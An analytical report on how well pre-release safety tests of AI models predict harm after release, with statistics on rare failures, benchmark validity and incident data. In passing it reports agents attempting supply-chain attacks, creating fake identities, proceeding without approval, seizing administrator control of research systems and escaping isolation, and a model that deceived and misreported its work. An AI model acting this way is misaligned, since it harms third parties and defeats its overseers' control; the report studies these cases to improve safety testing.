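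By contrast, a new test that UK AISI published on 28 September found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In such an attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the models to carry out the attacks, which all took place in a simulation.

Both sets of results may be correct. OpenAI's results covered coding, browsing and office work, while UK AISI's covered simulated supply-chain attacks. A model can become more careful in one kind of work and less careful in another, so a general claim that it is "better aligned" is little help in predicting its behaviour in a particular use.

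Ability could also explain some of the difference. If the rates count only completed attacks, a more skilful model will have a higher rate even if it tries no more often. For example, if two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and one almost always succeeds while the other succeeds a fifth of the time, their rates would be about 30% and 6%. A propensity test should therefore report attempts and successes separately.

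*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, notes that OpenAI's system card describes independent tests in which Astra attempted supply chain attacks and created fake identities. In some of these tests, Astra asked for permission, got no approval and carried on. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving these findings out of the launch announcement. The card still gave its readers a published warning about Astra, which nobody had for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

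### Why these rates don't apply to ordinary use

Testers got the 21% figure for Mythos 5 in July by giving agents hacking tasks and switching off the classifiers that would normally block many such requests. Most users don't ask for anything like this, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would attack someone across all its conversations or coding tasks. UK AISI says it can't yet tell from its July runs how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

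The instructions that come with a product also seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI ran its new test with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases, and it found a similar drop with Codex. These are preliminary results from OpenAI's own experiments, and OpenAI gives the size of the drop but not the original rate. If the original rate were 50%, a hundredfold drop would leave a rate of 0.5%, or 5,000 attacks in a million similar tasks.

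The rates are more relevant to people who use models under similar conditions. Some organisations can use Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, and developers run their own models every day without the usual protections. Even for these users, the rate would depend on their tasks, the instructions they give and what their agents can access.

### Harm before release

Testing a model before release can't prevent harm the model does before it is tested. In May, agents in an OpenAI training run used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed to create a repository on Hugging Face. In July, the research model led the break-in while OpenAI was measuring the model's abilities. On 19 July, agents running another internal model, from the same family as Astra, took administrator control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI did not intend to release either internal model.

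Release is still a sensible dividing line for risks that depend on large numbers of users, such as sycophancy or bad medical advice, because a model can do little of this damage while only a few researchers can talk to it. But an agent that can attack other computers becomes dangerous once its developer gives it tools and a possible route to the outside world, even if it has not been released. The risk then depends on how many agents are running, how long they run and what they can reach, and a small research team can launch tens of thousands of them.

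OpenAI has partly accepted this. It plans to test alignment throughout a model's development, including for models it uses only internally. In *Path to Astra*, it says its safeguards for models this capable have to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, during development as well as before release.

Earlier testing also creates risk. Testers can bring out more of a model's abilities by removing its safeguards and letting it work for longer, but these steps also made the July incidents more likely or more serious. A developer that follows the advice to bring out more of its models' abilities will take more risk in each test unless it also improves its security.

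Testing agents in a complete simulation, as UK AISI did with Astra, removes the need for live internet access. But a simulation may be less realistic, and a model that recognises it may behave differently. The simulation also has to be secure, since OpenAI had believed its agents were isolated too. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

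## Where tests predicted well, where they did not, and why

The table compares the seven cases. OpenAI forecast exact rates for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic made a looser prediction about Fable 5. In most of the other cases nobody wrote down a forecast, so the third column gives what the test results implied or what the developer concluded from them.

| Case | What testers measured | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Main cause |
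|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT | Replies to real past conversations | Rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Most rates fairly close, one 21 times the forecast | Both directions | Simulated conditions differed from the live product |
| GPT-4o update | Skills, safety and users' approval | Good enough to release | Obvious flattery within two days | Risk understated | No release test for sycophancy |
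| Claude Fable 5 | Resistance to jailbreaks | Narrow jailbreaks likely, universal ones slow and costly | A narrow one within three days, no known universal one | None clear so far | Vague forecast and little time to check it |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Hacking by a model working alone | Little risk of mostly autonomous attacks | A handful of break-ins, with Claude doing most of the work | Risk understated | Tests left out skilled human partners |
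| Better methods | Puzzle-solving with standard software | Scores close to the models' limits | Scores 23 to 70 points higher | Ability understated | Testers' software and budgets held the models back |
| Biology and medicine | Expert knowledge of a model alone | Substantial help for ordinary people | No clear benefit on the main outcomes | Help overstated | People asked incomplete questions and misjudged answers |
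| Agents in 2026 | Rule-breaking, mostly by single agents | Occasional cheating | About 700 agents joined an attack | Risk understated | Agents shared information, and their isolation failed |

Four of the seven tests understated a risk or an ability, and one overstated how much a model would help. These counts don't show how often tests fail in general, partly because failures attract more attention than successes.

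### What made prediction easier or harder

Forecasts were most accurate for fairly common failures in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI could count many of these failures before release, and users asked for much the same things from the new model as from the old one.

Most safety benchmarks use inputs that are less like ordinary use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs compared prompts from the well-known benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts may still resemble the requests of deliberate attackers.

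A test also can't predict a harm that it doesn't measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 covered only known risks with predetermined triggers. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. But tests can also omit a harm that the developer knows about, as the GPT-4o case shows.

New ways of using a model cause a different problem, because a test may cover the relevant ability but not the conditions in which the model is later used. The espionage group's software and the agents' message board both changed what the models could do.

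Deliberate attackers make average failure rates less useful. If one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard, an ordinary user will probably never type it, but an attacker can search for it and then use it every day.

### Where the cases conflict

The cases differ most in how people's involvement changed the results. In the medical trial, people using the chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone, but in the espionage campaign, hackers got more out of Claude than tests of the model alone had suggested.

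Skill probably explains part of the difference, but in one study doctors, who are also skilled, gained little from a language model. Feedback may matter as much as skill. A hacker quickly finds out whether a password works and can try again, while someone deciding whether to rest at home or call an ambulance may get only one chance. Developers therefore can't correct every capability score in the same direction, because the same score may understate what a persistent expert with good software can do with the model and overstate how much the model helps a frightened person with a headache.

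OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20, even though the behaviour was fairly common and appeared in ordinary conversations. Common behaviour and familiar inputs help forecasts only if the test also reproduces the conditions of the live product.

Fable 5 is a partial exception, because Anthropic's forecast has not clearly failed despite deliberate attacks. But it is easier to predict what kind of jailbreak people will find than how many they will find or when.

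### How much a clean test can rule out

Even a test with perfectly realistic inputs has trouble with rare failures. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. Its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, taking logarithms gives np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

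*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents that are given more freedom after a clean record. Ten clean actions are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26% (the approximation is a little off for so few trials). If a person approved each of those actions, the record measures how often the agent fails with a reviewer present, but the operator wants to know how often it will fail without one.

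Carroll and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it:

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 120 times in 1.2 billion real ones. The developer would need about 30 million simulated conversations without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10 million. With one million, the bound is three in a million, which would allow 3,600 failures in the 1.2 billion real conversations.

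*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation only as a first approximation, assuming that the conversations are independent and conditions stay fixed. A popular jailbreak would violate both assumptions, because thousands of people could copy it within a day.

### How strong the evidence from a clean test is

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but not how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur answers that second question with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a result is under one hypothesis as under another. She compares a model that has a given harm rate with a safer model that has half that rate:

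likelihood ratio = ((1 − safer model's rate) ÷ (1 − worse model's rate))ⁿ

AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of answering all 520 without giving a harmful answer. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 7.4%, so the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce no harmful answers. The next table, calculated from Kaur's figures, shows how quickly this evidence disappears as harm becomes rarer.

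| Harm rates of the two models | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 times as likely from the safer model | 7 times as likely from the safer model |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times as likely from the safer model | 1.5 times as likely from the worse model |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times as likely from the safer model | 1.9 times as likely from the worse model |

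One harmful answer counts in a model's favour in the first row because the worse model would give about five on average.

Suppose a regulator starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be testing either of the two models in a given row of the table. If the test finds no harm, the probability that the model is the worse of the two falls from 50% to about 7% in the first row, but only to about 49% in the last. Comparing models that differ more hardly helps when the harm is rare. A test would be only 1.05 times as likely to find no harm in a model that never does harm as in one with a harm rate of 0.01%.

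Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a given testing budget. For a test that finds no harm to be ten times as likely with the safer model as with the other, testers need 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, about 46,000 at 0.01% and about 460,000 at 0.001%. The largest of the eight test sets she audited has 2,100 prompts.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and thinks before testing that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It then needs test results that are 100 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. That takes 915 prompts without a harmful response at a harm rate of 1%, and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

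### When trials are not independent

These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds little information. Kaur gives a rough correction:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. If none of the prompts produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

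In targeted red-teaming, a skilled attacker learns from each failed prompt, so 100 prompts in one campaign are not 100 independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To repeat it, a different tester has to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

One red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It would then be nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one (90% against 10%). A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to give equally strong evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the red team instead broke 85% of safe models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure its own. Kaur recommends running the red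 team against a model known to have the dangerous ability, but few developers appear to report doing this.

In the public bounty before Fable 5's release, participants found two single-task jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, or one per 50,000. That rate measures how often participants found a jailbreak, so an attacker who had already learned one could succeed far more often.

Agents that keep trying create a related problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 attempts. The researchers then ask how many attempts the agent could make after release while they remain 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%.

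The clean record covers at least 169 attempts at single steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would finish within ten attempts about 1.3% of the time if it kept its progress, but at most 0.07% of the time if it had to start again after each failure.

The agents in the July incidents left messages and working accounts for one another, so the second assumption is probably closer to how they behaved. Both figures also assume that an agent is no more likely to succeed at a step after release than in the test, which the test can't show.

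### Measuring failures too rare to count

One way to estimate some rare failures before they happen is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts, on a transformed scale, and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

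In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough for a rough warning, but a model wrote all the prompts, and the method assumes that prompts after release will come from the same source as those in the test. The study therefore shows that a small test can predict the results of a larger test of the same kind, which is easier than predicting what real users will do.

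Another approach is importance sampling. Testers alter a model so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from just 500 answers. When the researchers took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers to each request, the models gave at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively. Rewording a request could change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt does little to predict the rate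 for another.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. Their method requires a fixed prompt and a failure the tester has already defined, and they tried it on models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. It could help a developer measure a known danger more precisely, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI recognize the need to test for sycophancy.

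### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Testers can estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure they haven't seen yet. The idea comes from ecology, where a naturalist who keeps finding new species has probably not seen them all. Under the Good–Turing estimate, if 20 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

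*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. The method puts an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

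That much testing gives only a fairly weak guarantee, and the result depends on how finely the judge divides failures into kinds. The method also counts a minor bug and a deleted database equally. Li and colleagues point out that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Weighting tests by real use

Developers could make existing benchmarks more informative by taking account of how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

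weighted failure rate = share of harmful requests not refused × share of real queries in that category

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the mix of requests in WildChat.

| Category | Not refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Weighted failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
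| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column shows the results of applying the formula to the paper's inputs. Yu and colleagues report about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from the inputs and put the two categories in the wrong order.

The model's failure rate on the benchmark is about 9 times as high for violence as for self-harm, but the weighted rate is about 140 times as high. The weighted rate is still a rough forecast, because benchmark prompts may be much more extreme than real requests in the same category.

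A weighted rate also measures how common failures are, not how bad they are. One answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of sexual stories, and help with a biological weapon would barely affect the rate because so few people ask for it. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring severity separately, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of harm.

### Whether HarmBench measures one property

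Weighting works best if each score measures a distinct kind of behaviour. HarmBench reports how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked whether this rate measures a single tendency to refuse, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford researchers.

On three of four sets of harmful prompts, models passed 92% to 94% of the time on average, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Only the fourth set, HarmBench, still separated the models well.

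HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and used the rest to predict which of those prompts each model passed. The best prediction error was 0.322 with one score per model and 0.258 with a separate score for each type of request, which suggests that more than one tendency lies behind the answers.

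The copyright prompts account for much of the difference, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it. Without them, using two scores still worked better than using one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Models that did well on direct requests also tended to do well on requests in a longer context, with an estimated correlation of 0.785. A total score that excludes copyright might therefore be a reasonable, if imperfect, summary of refusal.

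The audit relied on two AI models to judge the answers, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method. They also did not compare scores with what happened after release, so the audit addresses construct validity but not predictive validity. A score that mixes several things could still predict an outcome that does too, such as the total number of complaints about a model.

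HarmBench's total score is a poor predictor of any one particular harm, because two models with the same total can fail on quite different prompts. A developer worried about hacking would learn more from the benchmark's 67 cybercrime prompts than from the total, but even a model that passed all 67 could still fail on about 4% of such prompts.

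## Why a simple comparison of scores and harms misleads

Even with hundreds of released models, the correlation between their test scores and the number of incidents each was later involved in could be badly misleading about whether tests predict harm. Developers act on bad scores, the worst models may never reach users, some models' harms are easier to count than others', and attackers can choose which model to misuse.

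### Developers act on warnings

A test for dangerous abilities is meant to predict Y(0), the harm a model would cause without extra safeguards. After release, people can observe only Y(m), the harm the model causes with safeguards m, which the developer chose partly because of the test.

In an invented example, a test flags five of ten models, and the developers of those five respond with safeguards that remove 90% of the harm the models would otherwise have done.

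| | Harms per million conversations without extra safeguards, Y(0) | Harms per million conversations observed, Y(m) |
|---|---|---|
| Five flagged models | 10 | 1 |
| Five unflagged models | 2 | 2 |

The test correctly flagged the models that were five times as dangerous as the others. But in the observed data, the flagged models look half as dangerous as the others. The correlation between a flag and harm is +1 in the first column and −1 in the second. Someone who saw only the second column might recommend dropping the test and the safeguards that came with it. Without those safeguards, the flagged models would cause ten times as much harm.

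The better the safeguards, the more they distort the comparison. If they removed half the harm, the flagged models would cause 5 harms per million, still more than the 2 per million from the unflagged models. If they removed 80%, both groups would cause 2 and the test would appear to have no predictive value. Above 80%, the flagged models would cause less harm than the unflagged ones, and the test would appear to flag the safer models.

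Doctors have the same problem with models that predict which patients will get worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors then give fluids and a steroid and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate. An earlier paper by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, describes the same problem.

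*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about calibration. If a model's predicted risks match what happens to patients both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then using it made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom they had no effect. By the same reasoning, if a developer forecasts the harm a model would do without extra safeguards, and those forecasts keep coming true after the developer adds the safeguards, then the safeguards aren't working. The proof covers a simple case in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one, so it doesn't apply exactly to AI models, most of which already have some safeguards.

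Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it was. In another example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a long predicted survival. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited most. Without it they die sooner, so the prediction looks more accurate than before. Something similar could happen if a system card attracted attackers to a model by reporting that it was excellent at hacking. This is probably less common than the opposite effect, because developers usually respond to a warning by adding protection.

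Leaving out the models that received extra safeguards doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe a similar problem in medicine, where untreated patients are disproportionately those with a low predicted risk. In the invented example, the five remaining models would all have the same test result, so we couldn't calculate a correlation between test results and harm.

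This bias affects some comparisons much more than others. OpenAI registered its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model was in use, so it could not have changed the release to prevent the misbehaviour it predicted.

### The worst models may never be released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

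Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", meaning it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI therefore had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September used a different model.

The warnings about GPT-6.1 Astra may have been right, but there are no conversations with ordinary users to check them against. A list of released models would leave it out. If developers regularly hold back the models with the worst scores, the listed models will have fairly similar scores, and the correlation between scores and harm will usually be weaker than if every model were included.

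Psychologists call this restriction of range. A university that wants to know whether its entrance exam predicts students' results has the same difficulty, because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = ur ÷ √(1 + (u² − 1)r²)

Here r is the correlation among released models, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all tested models divided by the standard deviation among released ones. If r is 0.30 and selection halved the standard deviation of scores, u is 2 and the corrected correlation is 0.60 ÷ √1.27, or about 0.53.

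With a correlation of 0.30, scores account for 9% of the variance in harm among released models, and other factors account for 91%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation of scores quadruples their contribution, from 9 units to 36, while the other factors still contribute 91. Scores then account for 36 of 127 units, or about 28% of the variance, and the correlation rises to 0.53, the square root of 0.28.

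The correction makes several assumptions:

- Harm rises with the score in a straight line, with the same slope for unreleased models as for released ones.
- Models vary around that line by the same amount at every score.
- The developer chose which models to release using this score alone.
- Someone knows how widely scores varied among all the models tested.

These assumptions are hard to defend for AI models. Developers base release decisions on many tests and on commercial considerations. If they release a badly scoring model only when they have other good reasons to think it is safe, the badly scoring models that get released will be unusually safe, and the formula will correct too little.

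Outsiders also rarely have the scores of unreleased models. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations.

The correction also doesn't make up for a small sample. With ten released models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.41 to 0.78. Correcting both ends gives −0.66 to 0.93, which still doesn't show whether the true correlation is positive or negative.

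### Some models' harms are easier to count

The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reported incidents = conversations × harms per conversation × share of harms reported

Two invented models show how much the first and last of these can matter.

| | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Total harms | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
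| Model A | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Model B | 50 million | 5 | 250 | 10% | 25 |

Model B is five times as harmful per conversation, but model A has 20 times as many reported incidents, so a test that correctly rated B as more dangerous would look wrong. The bias can also make a test look better than it is. The most capable models often attract the most users and press coverage, so capability scores might correlate with incidents only because high-scoring models are popular. Large differences in use are realistic, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

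Incident counts usually come from two public databases. One of these, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles for human editors to review. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm, and that its editors don't independently judge every claim. An entry therefore doesn't establish that anyone was harmed or that an AI system was to blame.

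The other database, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is largely automated. The monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It then uses language models to determine which events count as incidents, or as hazards that could plausibly lead to one.

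*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Much of this difference comes from how the two work. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit that newspapers cover again a month later can appear as a new incident. It also picks up articles that discuss a problem in general without describing a particular case.

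Both databases miss far more harms than they record. Before a harm reaches either one, someone has to notice it, realise that an AI system was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues write that a US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral will probably get into a database, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't.

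Harms that build up slowly are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. A test for emotional reliance could therefore predict this harm well and still show no correlation with recorded incidents.

Well-known companies are more likely to appear in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analysed 1,901 incidents and linked OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. It also warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI's ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether its models are more dangerous than those of a less famous rival.

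Mengesha and colleagues use conversations about suicide and self-harm to show how raw counts can mislead. They estimated how many such conversations US users had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times as many |
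| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations on these subjects | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Bad replies per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | down by 44% |

The entries in both databases suggest that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous, while the estimates suggest that each conversation was becoming safer. The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's failure rates on difficult conversations to every conversation and every company's chatbot, so 60 bad replies in 100 is probably much too high. Their uncertainty analysis gives about a 59% chance that use rose while the rate of bad replies fell, and about a 10% chance that both rose. They couldn't classify the trend in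 the remaining 32% of cases. The estimates also measure model behaviour rather than harm, and most bad replies may not have led to any injury.

The same example shows how a company can look worse because it measures a problem. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries for 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 individual harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of them OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. By May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini. Developers' threat reports on hacking similarly overrepresent companies that look for misuse and publish what they find.

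New reporting laws may not help outsiders much. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that none of them requires the reports to be made public.

### Attackers can switch models

People who want to misuse an AI model can usually try several. Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with scam messages and all use whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. From the first year to the second, only model A's safeguards change.

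| | Jailbreak success rate in tests, year 1 | Criminal users, year 1 | Jailbreak success rate in tests, year 2 | Criminal users, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1,000 | 2% | 0 |
| Model B | 10% | 0 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Model C | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |

In the first year, B and C appear equally safe, although B is twice as easy to jailbreak. In the second year, the number of criminals misusing B rises from zero to 1,000 with no change in the model or its score. The harm from B depends on other models' safeguards as well as its own, so Y(m) for any one model has to account for the safeguards on all of them.

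Switching can raise or lower the correlation. In this example, it exaggerates the difference between the easiest model and the rest, and hides the differences among the rest. It also makes one developer's improvements look more valuable than they are. A's developer could report that it had eliminated criminal use of its model, but just as many criminals would be using AI as before. The improvements would slow them down a little, from an average of five attempts to get an answer to ten.

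Attackers' choice of model is hard to predict. A skilled group might choose the most capable model even if its safeguards are harder to get past, while a less ambitious group might use an open-weight model that nobody can monitor.

There appears to be no published measurement of how often attackers switch. Anthropic found hackers using its older models but none using Fable 5. This may be because hackers prefer less protected models, but they had also had little time to use Fable 5. Mengesha and colleagues explain that better data are hard to get because attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. They could not determine whether AI-related cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure.

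### Whether these biases excuse every failed prediction

Someone could object that these biases make claims about tests unfalsifiable, because a defender of the test could explain away any result. If a flagged model causes harm, the defender can say the test was right, and if it causes none, the defender can say the safeguards worked.

Extra safeguards can't explain why a test missed a harm if the model passed, because the developer had no warning to act on. Tests failed in this way before both the GPT-4o update and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Acting on warnings makes false alarms hard to identify, but it hides few of the dangers that a test missed.

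Investigators can also check the claim that safeguards prevented harm. If it is true, the safeguards in the example with ten models should stop about nine harms for every one that gets through. If the developer's records show only one blocked harmful request per million conversations, the flagged models' Y(0) was probably nearer 2 than 10, and the test exaggerated the danger. The check is imperfect because some blocked requests would never have led to harm, and some people don't ask because they expect a refusal.

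An experiment would give a clearer answer. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain that leaving a randomly chosen group of patients untreated allows an unbiased check of the original prediction. A responsible developer wouldn't remove the safeguards against biological weapons for a random group of users, but it could run such an experiment on milder problems such as flattery. Other study designs can reduce the biases where an experiment would be too dangerous.

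Critics can also ask defenders to commit to their corrections in advance. If a developer says before release how much harm it expects its safeguards to prevent, and publishes the scores of models it holds back, it has much less room to explain away a bad result.

Some predictions can never be tested. If GPT-6.1 Astra is never released to the public, nobody will find out whether it would have harmed its users. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) argues that, without experimental data, evaluations of medical prediction models that trigger treatment need strong assumptions, can give only a best-case limit, or don't estimate anything meaningful.

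A lack of harm after a warning isn't evidence for or against the test. If a model causes one harm per million conversations, its safeguards may have prevented 90% of the ten it would otherwise have caused, or they may have done nothing because it would only ever have caused one. The observed rate is the same in both cases.

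## How to run a retrospective comparison

In a retrospective comparison, researchers take models that developers have already released, work out what their tests implied at the time, and check this against the harm that followed. The closest precedent comes from drug regulation, where Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, by katheride on a medical college library's website, summarises the study.

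By February 2017, 71 of the medicines (32%) had accumulated a total of 123 new safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 safety communications. Downing and colleagues then looked for facts known at approval that were associated with these events. Medicines that had received accelerated approval, which lets patients have a drug earlier based on less complete evidence, had about 2.2 times as many safety events as the rest.

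Those facts included the type of drug and the speed of the review. The study therefore shows which medicines deserve closer monitoring, but not how well their trial results predicted the problems. Downing also told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether the "right number" of safety events was being discovered.

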